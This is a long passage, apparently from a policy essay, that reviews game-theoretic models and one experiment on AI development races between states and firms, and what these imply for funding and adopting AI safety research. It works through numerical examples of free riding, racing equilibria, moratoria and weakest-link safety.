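
A state that pays for safety research loses only money in the waiting game, but in a race it may also lose its lead. Safety work takes researchers, chips and months that the state could have used to build a more powerful system sooner.

In the earlier example, the programme costs 40 billion dollars and is worth 60 billion to A and 50 billion to B, so A nets 20 billion by paying. If the first state to reach advanced AI also wins a prize worth 100 billion, and moving people and chips to the programme lowers A's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, A loses an average of 25 billion in expected prize money. Paying then leaves A 5 billion worse off, so it stops. It would still pay if the programme lowered its chance by less than 20 points.

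B nets only 10 billion, so the same loss of speed would deter it even more. Each state now does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so the two equilibria in which one of them pays disappear. Tossing a coin to decide who pays no longer helps, because the loser would rather break the deal.

The two states' joint gain from the programme is still 70 billion, because the 25 billion that A gives up goes to B, whose chance of winning rises. If they split the cost and slowed down by the same amount, neither would fall behind, and A would net 40 billion and B 30 billion. But each would have to trust the other not to speed up again.

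### Teams that trade safety for speed

Most formal work on this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute later published in *AI & Society* (2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

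A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation at the time, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The cost is therefore ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

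s = µ / (e × n)

or the team chooses full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, and µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. An extra rival makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

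| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces risk. Surprisingly, more knowledge about capabilities increases it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks when the second team is close behind, which is common.

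There are exceptions. When µ and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Adding rivals can also reduce the danger if teams know only their own capabilities. In that case, with µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

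In the model, the highest score always wins, regardless of luck, and the losers' safety work benefits no one. The second assumption is a serious limitation for a question about public goods.

### What rival states know about each other

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes both assumptions. In its model, two states race for a powerful and dangerous military technology. The state that performs better is more likely to win but not certain to, and its advantage grows with m, the "decisiveness" of the race. If one state leads by 0.1 in performance, its chance of winning is e^(0.1m) / (e^(0.1m) + 1), which is 62 percent when m is 5 and 88 percent when m is 20.

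More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a competitor's odds of winning. This may help explain why physicists in several countries kept publishing results on nuclear fission while a bomb still looked remote, and why American scientists began to conceal their results when a bomb looked achievable.

Decisiveness also changes how openness about capabilities affects safety. Two states that learn each other's capabilities can both relax if the gap is wide, but both cut safety sharply if it is narrow. In the simulations, which set µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is the safer condition when m is below about 6 and the more dangerous one above that. So the finding that openness is dangerous depends partly on the assumption that the best performer always wins.

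A mistaken belief about a rival's progress can speed up a race, as the missile race of the 1950s shows. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of the rush.

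For research funding, the most useful part of the paper is an extension in which the loser's safety matters too, perhaps because both states run risky tests on the way. Let γ be the winner's share of overall safety, from 1 (only the winner matters) down to 0.5 (both matter equally). When neither state knows its capability, and both are already cutting corners, each state's safety level is its old level multiplied by

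γ + (1 − γ)(1 − enmity)

With γ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.9, the multiplier is 0.55, so each state provides 45 percent less safety than before. Part of each state's effort now protects a world in which its rival has won, which it values little. Emery-Xu and his co-authors call this a "public-good effect". It is a kind of free riding, but it grows with enmity. If the states didn't mind who won, the multiplier would be 1 and they would provide as much safety as before.

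These results assume that each state's budget is fixed, so more safety means less performance. A government that raised new money for safety research would face a somewhat different choice.

### More companies, and racing at a loss

Since companies do most of the frontier work, the number of companies may matter as much as the number of states. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the danger rises.

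They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms still race. Dziuda explains why in a 2026 article by UChicago Harris, the policy school where two of the three work: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would harm a firm that had dropped out as much as one that had stayed in.

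An invented example shows how this can be rational. Success is worth 50 to the firm that wins, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. Even the winner expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so each firm would prefer no race. But if its one rival is racing anyway, a firm expects −40 if it stays out and 0.6 × 25 − 40 = −25 if it joins with an even chance of winning. If each firm expects the other to race, both join and expect to lose 25, though both would get zero if neither raced. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a related model to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe.

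Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It reduces the danger only when few enough firms are racing, because they then spend some of the extra resources on safety, and it increases the danger when the race is crowded. An unrestricted subsidy is therefore a poor way to buy safety unless the government also limits the number of firms racing.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different result about numbers in an earlier model. Each player decides how far to restrain its technology, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless choice. This makes restraint a weakest-link good, the class for which Hirshleifer expected the least free riding. But because the players are competing, one that is more careful than the most reckless player gives up strength without reducing the danger, so everyone matches the most reckless.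 If a small advantage is decisive enough, all players drop every restraint, even if they value winning far less than they fear catastrophe.

Two rivals are the worst case in this model if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. The temptation to loosen restraints is then roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This expression equals 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

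Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and his co-authors because Polborn's model allows a losing system to do harm. In the Armstrong model only the winning system can, so a team with many rivals worries less about its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, adding rivals hardly reduces that worry, and it makes a small advantage less likely to decide who wins. It is unclear which model better fits two great powers with many companies each. Merging companies to make AI safer may be a good idea, but the theory behind it is less settled than its supporters might hope.

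### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates dates for the race. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies, or labs, in one country each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each lab also puts 5 percent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

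A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them have at stake. The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not happened yet. It rises with capability and with the speed of progress. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and lowers the hazard at every later stage. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, though it also spends longer at that level.

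Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard, added up over the whole takeoff, before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab the answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, reflecting the labs' preference for earlier profits. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the total is about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule set one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff, 0.25 percent would be enough to justify the delay.

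Of the gap between these figures, 0.5 points arise because a racing lab ignores the two thirds of its hazard that falls on its rivals. The other 7.5 points come from its fear of losing the prize. The outcomes are far apart:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
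| Separate labs, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab acting alone can achieve little of this. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

Gan also raises the share of computing power that every lab in the model devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe in the race only from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. The risk in the race stays high partly because the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which is all that remains after safety. Gan concludes that safety audits, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, could lower the risk but would not slow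 the race.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing labs spend half their computing power on research. Gan therefore built the 18-month race into the model. The model's contribution is the comparison with a common rule, which depends on several inputs.

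The benefit of a common rule depends most obviously on the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a fall of 21 points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ is consistent with labs racing at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these should be lower than the chance at full speed because they do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

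Slowing down is useful in this model only because safety researchers keep learning. Otherwise, delay would only lengthen the exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Gan also assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns, so five times as much computing power for safety speeds up learning by only about 62 percent. If safety researchers are badly short of chips, a bigger safety budget should help more than Gan expects.

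In Gan's model, a race cuts the time safety research has to produce results, but it can't cut labs' safety budgets, because Gan fixes them. Labs in the model gain nothing from the computing power used to serve customers, so a lab that could choose would move it into safety. Each lab also chooses one speed at the start and keeps to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study firms that set their own pace towards a safety threshold, and find that firms don't race when the danger is high enough.

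A more unusual result is that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear all of the hazard that its own research added. Gan notes, however, that real releases come late, that labs would keep some work private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

### How people behave in a small race

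Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people. They recruited 471 volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each volunteer played a company in a technology race and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

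The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, and reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if the winner had played unsafe in every round.

A small amount of unsafe play was very profitable. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe ties, and each earns 59 units. If he makes a single unsafe move instead, he wins and can expect about 99 units, even in the group with the highest risk. If he plays unsafe in every round, he can expect only about 12.

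| Maximum chance of a setback | Players analysed | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would act more safely with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60, but the players did not. The players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

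The 10 percent group did play unsafe more often than the other two. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation and barely significant in both comparisons (p = 0.049). But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. When they controlled for nationality and other traits, the differences were no longer significant.

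The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In a simple regression, the odds that a player would play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In a fuller regression, they were about 1.9 times as high for a player who had just played safe and was about level with the rival. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, the corresponding figure was only about 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance.

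Evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In the simple regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. Falling behind was associated with more unsafe play only in the two fuller regressions, and only when both players had just played safe. That association was significant in one regression (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate had the opposite sign. None of these patterns was part of the study's original plan.

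The experiment is decent evidence that people match a rival's recklessness. It is weaker evidence about public goods, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it and players could not pay for research that would make both companies safer.

### When the research protects a rival too

Nearly all of these models leave out the possibility that a project could use a safety method its rival has discovered. Each project makes only its own system safer, and others benefit only because that system is less likely to cause a disaster. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is an exception. In its model, firms may rush to release AI for fear of losing the first-mover advantage, but they may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. A race can therefore coexist with the free riding that Hirshleifer described.

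A small change to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives some idea of what published research would do. Suppose someone publishes a method that removes a fraction r of whatever danger remains in the winner's AI, and that using it costs no speed. The chance of success is then r + (1 − r)s. Cutting safety still helps a team to win, but each cut now adds less danger, by a factor of 1 − r, so teams cut more. For two teams that know nobody's capabilities, with µ and e at 1, the results are:

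| Danger the published method removes | Safety level each team then chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0 | 20% |

A weak method makes the world more dangerous, because the teams give up more safety than the method provides. Once they have no precautions left to drop, any further improvement in the method reduces the danger. The two teams would reject the 20 percent method even if it were free, because it lowers each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.20. Both would welcome the 80 percent method, which raises the payoff to 0.40.

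Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found the same kind of "risk compensation" in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models two states deciding when to use a risky technology. The labs in Gan's model compensate only partly. When safety research becomes more productive, they race faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. How much a real developer would cancel is an empirical question, and probably depends on how many of its precautions it could still drop.

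Whether a race would stop a state from funding such research at all depends on how much the research slows the state down. A state should fund a programme unless the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds the programme's net gain. On the figures in the previous section, a $10 billion programme would leave the United States about $55 billion better off. If winning the race is worth $1 trillion, the country should fund the programme unless it lowers the chance of winning by more than 5.5 percentage points. If winning is worth $10 trillion, the limit is about half a percentage point.

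That programme would cost about $1 billion a year, well under 1 percent of what Bengio and colleagues expect the world to invest in AI this year. Spending that much should hardly slow a leading country down. Moving a few hundred of its best researchers from capability work to safety might slow it, so a government that fears losing the race has good reason to hire people whom the leading companies don't already employ. The race is a much stronger reason to doubt that those companies would take the months they need to apply the findings than to doubt that a government would fund the research.

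## The view that shared danger changes the race

An AI catastrophe could kill the winners of the race along with the losers. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this little weight, since its teams never think a disaster is worse than a bitter enemy's victory. A government that thought extinction far worse than coming second would have a selfish reason to be more careful and to want its rival to be more careful too.

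### When a sprint also hurts the sprinter

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a careful pace and a sprint. In the model, a sprint by either country endangers both equally.

Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 to a country and coming second is worth 20. At equal speeds each has an even chance of winning, but a careful country has only a 25 percent chance against one that sprints. If anyone sprints, the danger has an expected cost of 30 to each country. One country's expected payoffs are then:

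| | Rival is careful | Rival sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60 | 10 |
| Country sprints | 50 | 30 |

A country that sprints against a careful rival adds 20 to its expected winnings but loses 30 to the shared danger, so it does better to stay careful. Mutual care is therefore an equilibrium. If the loss from the danger were only 10, both countries would sprint and earn 50 each, although they would have earned 60 each if both had stayed careful. In general, mutual care is stable if the shared loss is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the values of coming first and second, and x is a careful country's chance of beating one that sprints.

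It is also an equilibrium for both countries to sprint. If the rival sprints, the country faces the danger whatever it does, so it compares only its chances of winning and sprints as well. This would still be true if the harm were 3,000 instead of 30. Shared danger can therefore keep two countries careful if they already are, but it can't by itself stop a race that has already begun.

### AI that obeys its owner

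States also want AI to be safe so that they can use it. An army gains little from a system that ignores orders or fails unpredictably, so a state that pays for safety research gets part of the benefit itself.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes this argument, saying that unpredictability "can make it challenging to use advanced AI in defense" (quoted in Breaking Defense). DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, describes AI Forge, a programme that covers control, resistance to attack and interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does). The programme concentrates on national security needs that commercial research doesn't already meet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the government invest in interpretability research and favour interpretable systems when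 it buys AI.

A private return of this kind could persuade state A to fund the programme in the earlier race example, where paying left it 5 billion dollars worse off. If the research also made A's own military systems worth 10 billion more, A would gain 5 billion overall. B, which would have lost 15 billion by paying, would still refuse even with the same gain.

A state probably gains most from research on failures that its army expects to meet in normal use. It has less reason to study how a far more capable system might deceive its makers. It may also keep its findings secret, in which case the research protects nobody else. Wanting reliable weapons does not guarantee patience either. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), military competitors who believe they are in an arms race may cut corners on testing.

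### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two selfish developers would hold back without a government forcing them to. They model the developers as firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a risk of disaster that depends on how far the leading firm is above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

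Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which firms go at full speed forever, with pacing, in which firms raise their capability in step with the safety threshold and take no risk. If one pacing firm is behind, the leader may wait for it to catch up.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would hurt a racing firm as much as the changing one it actually faces. In equilibria where firms respond only to their current positions, there are three regions:

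| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get when both race. If the hazard is smaller than this, racing is worth the risk even when the rival races too. Between the two limits, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither wants to slow down alone. Above the upper limit, the leading firm would slow down even if its rival kept racing, because the leader's progress determines how much danger there is. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't limit the danger this way, because the rival would keep advancing without it.

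The heads of two leading AI companies talk as if they were in the middle region. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reports a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

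Under the pacing strategy, the leading firm still races if it is already far above the safety threshold. A pause would leave both firms exposed to danger for a long time while safety caught up, and they would also give up growth.

### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

In earlier models, better safety methods can tempt rivals to take more risks. But Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint, because a firm then gives up less speed by keeping pace with safety.

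Suppose that the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by κ for each unit above it. With the same profit figures and a discount rate of 3 (the units of time are arbitrary), their formulas give these boundaries:

| Safety progress, as a share of firms' top speed | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | κ below 2.9 | 2.9 to 7.5 | Above 7.5 |
| 90% | κ below 2.2 | 2.2 to 4.8 | Above 4.8 |
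| Approaching 100% | κ below 2 | 2 to 4 | Above 4 |

If κ is 6, raising the speed of safety progress from 50 to 90 percent of the firms' top speed removes the racing equilibrium. If κ is 3, the racing equilibrium survives however close safety progress comes to that top speed. When safety progress is close to that speed, racing firms pull ahead of it so slowly that they add little danger, and this danger shrinks along with the advantage of racing. The result for κ = 3 depends on danger rising gradually. If it jumped to a fixed level at the threshold, fast enough safety progress would end the racing equilibrium.

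### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have stronger systems in-house than the ones they have released. To model this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before a firm's new capabilities become visible and begin to affect profits and risk. With this lag, a firm that is supposed to be pacing can race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

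Restraint in the middle region therefore lasts only if the lag is short, and how short depends on the danger. With the profit figures above and a constant hazard beyond the threshold, the longest lag that still allows restraint is about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, track their internal progress.

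More transparency doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both firms may race until disaster. If it is shorter, each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, because it loses little by waiting. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, a little more transparency can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only much faster detection restores it. If they have very little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

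### When a moratorium serves both states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. Two of the seven co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, so they have a stake in the answer. But the paper's calculations are easy to check.

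In the model, a state either races or pauses to work on safety. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and still wins causes none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. When uncertainty about superintelligence (σ) is high, a state gains less from racing against a rival that pauses.

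For two equally capable states, their formulas give:

| Case | Only racing | Both race or both pause | Only pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

In the winner-takes-all case, a moratorium is stable if both states think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would easily meet that condition. But a state would pause while its rival raced only if it thought a catastrophe would be about nine times as bad as a safe win would be good, because pausing alone reduces the risk so little. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if both race, 12 percent if only one pauses, and zero if both pause.

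Suppose instead that the states are unequal, so that the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time at equal speeds, and that C is 3. The frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a similar danger from a hostile laggard close behind the leader.

Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now but that the room may be growing. Their most generous assumption is that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe. That would require somebody to find a method that works, and their model doesn't include the cost of finding it.

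### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow anyone down

Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first released December 2025) that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way.

Suppose AGI is worth 50 to the state that deploys it first, costs 10 to deploy, and has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that does 200 in damage to each state. A state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10. If it waits, its rival deploys instead, and the state gains nothing but still faces the same 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so it can expect −40. It therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss.

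If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the two payoffs would be −50 and −80, and the state would still be 30 better off going first. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect", because the expected harm from catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows. The "suicide region" is the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms in a crowded market similarly race at a loss.

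Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive. In the example, waiting would be worth 0 if it meant that nobody deployed AGI, and the state would wait. The argument therefore depends on the rival deploying now whatever the state does. The RAND game of Abraham and colleagues gives the same result when the rival sprints. Tan says their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already in progress.

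Matters get worse if each state thinks it is the safer developer. Suppose a state puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent. Waiting is now worth −60, so going first leaves the state 50 better off, up from 30. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the gain would be 70. With the original catastrophe, the state would even rush to deploy an AGI worth nothing to keep its rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous.

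Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap". Each state may feel obliged to win for everyone's sake, though they can't both be the safer one. Tan sees the same reasoning in the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each justified competing partly by citing the danger of leaving AI to others. A limited AI disaster might speed up the race, because each side could take it as further proof that the other must not win.

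### How well the assumptions fit

The hopeful models apply only if leaders believe that the danger is large. Roussel and colleagues point to signs of growing concern, such as the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. More recently, over 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is hard to reconcile with a fear that the winner might be destroyed, though public slogans are weak evidence of private beliefs. Abraham and colleagues add that both governments would have to assess the danger in the same way and be able to check each other's behaviour.

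Tan's pessimism depends on the race having already started. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States may still have a choice between the two equilibria, but it could end up in the worse one if it is wrongly certain that China plans to race.

Tan expects that checking a rival's progress would calm a race while neither side was close to AGI, but would set off a sprint near the end, when the side that was behind could see it was about to lose. He therefore recommends combining these checks with an agreement to share the prize.

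Who would suffer from a catastrophe also matters. If only the careless state suffered, waiting would be worth 0 in Tan's first example, and a state would hold back even if its rival did not. But it would have little reason to care how safe its rival's systems were. Shared danger gives it that reason but weakens its motive to hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues also note that one country might be better than another at pushing the risks onto others, which would give it a weaker selfish reason to be careful.

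### Slowing down and paying for research

No state or company in these models chooses how much safety research to fund. Safety progress is fixed in Fudenberg and Koh's model and in Tan's, and safety budgets are fixed in Gan's. The models therefore explain why rivals might give researchers more time, but not who would pay the researchers.

Firms that had agreed to pace would still have a free-riding problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pacing firm that starts level with its rival at the safety threshold has a value proportional to 1 / (r − g(α − β)), where r is the discount rate. With the figures above, raising safety progress from 50 to 60 percent of top speed would make each firm about 4 percent more valuable. Each would get this benefit even if the other paid for the research, so each could wait for the other to pay even after they had stopped racing.

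A state can also have good reason to fund research without slowing down. In the Saviour's Trap example, a state could give its rival a method that raised the rival's chance of deploying safely from 70 to 80 percent. The state's payoff if the rival won would then rise by 20, and its own advantage from going first would fall from 50 to 30. The gift would be less attractive than this suggests if the state feared conquest by a rival whose AI worked as intended, because in Tan's model a state that loses to such a rival only misses the prize. But where catastrophe is the greater fear, even a state determined to win could gain by paying for safety research and giving it away.

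## Does one good result protect everyone?

A published safety method protects nobody until developers use it, whereas deflecting an asteroid protects every country, including those that did nothing. Wulfsohn's comparison with asteroids, in his essay for AI Impacts, covers only the search for a method, which every developer of a dangerous system then has to apply. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, others might still deploy dangerous ones.

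Finding a safety method looks like a single-best-effort good, while being safe looks more like a weakest-link good. Both comparisons are roughly right, but each has exceptions that affect who would pay.

### Three developers and one method

Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the overall risk is 27.1 percent. Someone then publishes a method that cuts the risk to 1 percent for any developer who applies it.

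The last column of the table uses the earlier example of state A, which stood to gain 60 billion dollars from a research programme costing 40 billion. The assumption here is that A would gain the full 60 billion only if all three developers used the results.

| Developers applying the method | Overall risk | Fall in risk | Value of the programme to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | None | 0 |
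| One | 19.8% | 7.3 points | 18 billion |
| Two | 11.8% | 15.3 points | 38 billion |
| All three | 3.0% | 24.1 points | 60 billion |

If only A's own developer applies the method, A would lose 22 billion by paying for the research. If two developers apply it, the research is still worth slightly less than it costs. A should pay only if it is fairly confident that all three developers will apply the method, and at least one of them may be in a rival country.

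The problem grows with the number of developers. With ten, the overall risk is 65.1 percent if nobody applies the method and 9.6 percent if everybody does. If only one applies it, the risk falls to 61.6 percent, a drop of about 6 percent of the possible reduction. If nine apply it and one refuses, the risk is 17.8 percent, nearly double the risk with full adoption. The number of developers who matter could rise quickly, because Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

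Cheap research can be worth funding even if many developers don't apply it. Suppose the $10 billion programme based on Shulman and Thornley's figures achieves its estimated value to the United States, about $65 billion, only if all ten developers apply the results. If only one did, the programme would be worth about $4 billion, less than its cost, and the country should not fund it. But a government can order companies on its own territory to use a method. If five of the ten were American and all five complied, the programme would be worth about $25 billion, still well above its cost.

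### How close to weakest link?

In the example, the first developer to apply the method lowers the risk by 7.3 points, the second by 8.0 and the third by 8.8. Because these reductions are similar in size, safety at this level of danger is closer to an aggregate-effort good than to a pure weakest-link good, where the risk would not fall until all three developers had applied the method.

The result changes if each system is far more dangerous. Suppose every developer has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which the method again cuts to 1 percent. The first developer to adopt it lowers the overall risk from 99.9 to 99.0 percent, the second to 90.2 percent, and the third to 3.0 percent, so almost all of the benefit depends on the last developer. People who expect a superintelligence to be catastrophic unless someone has solved alignment should therefore take the weakest-link comparison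 more seriously than people who think the danger is modest.

The level of danger also affects whether developers will accept the safety tax. Suppose a catastrophe costs each of the three developers 100, whoever causes it. When each system carries a 10 percent risk, a developer gains 7.3 before the tax by applying the method alone, and 8.8 if the other two already apply it. If the tax is 10, nobody applies the method, although each developer would be 14 better off if all three did.

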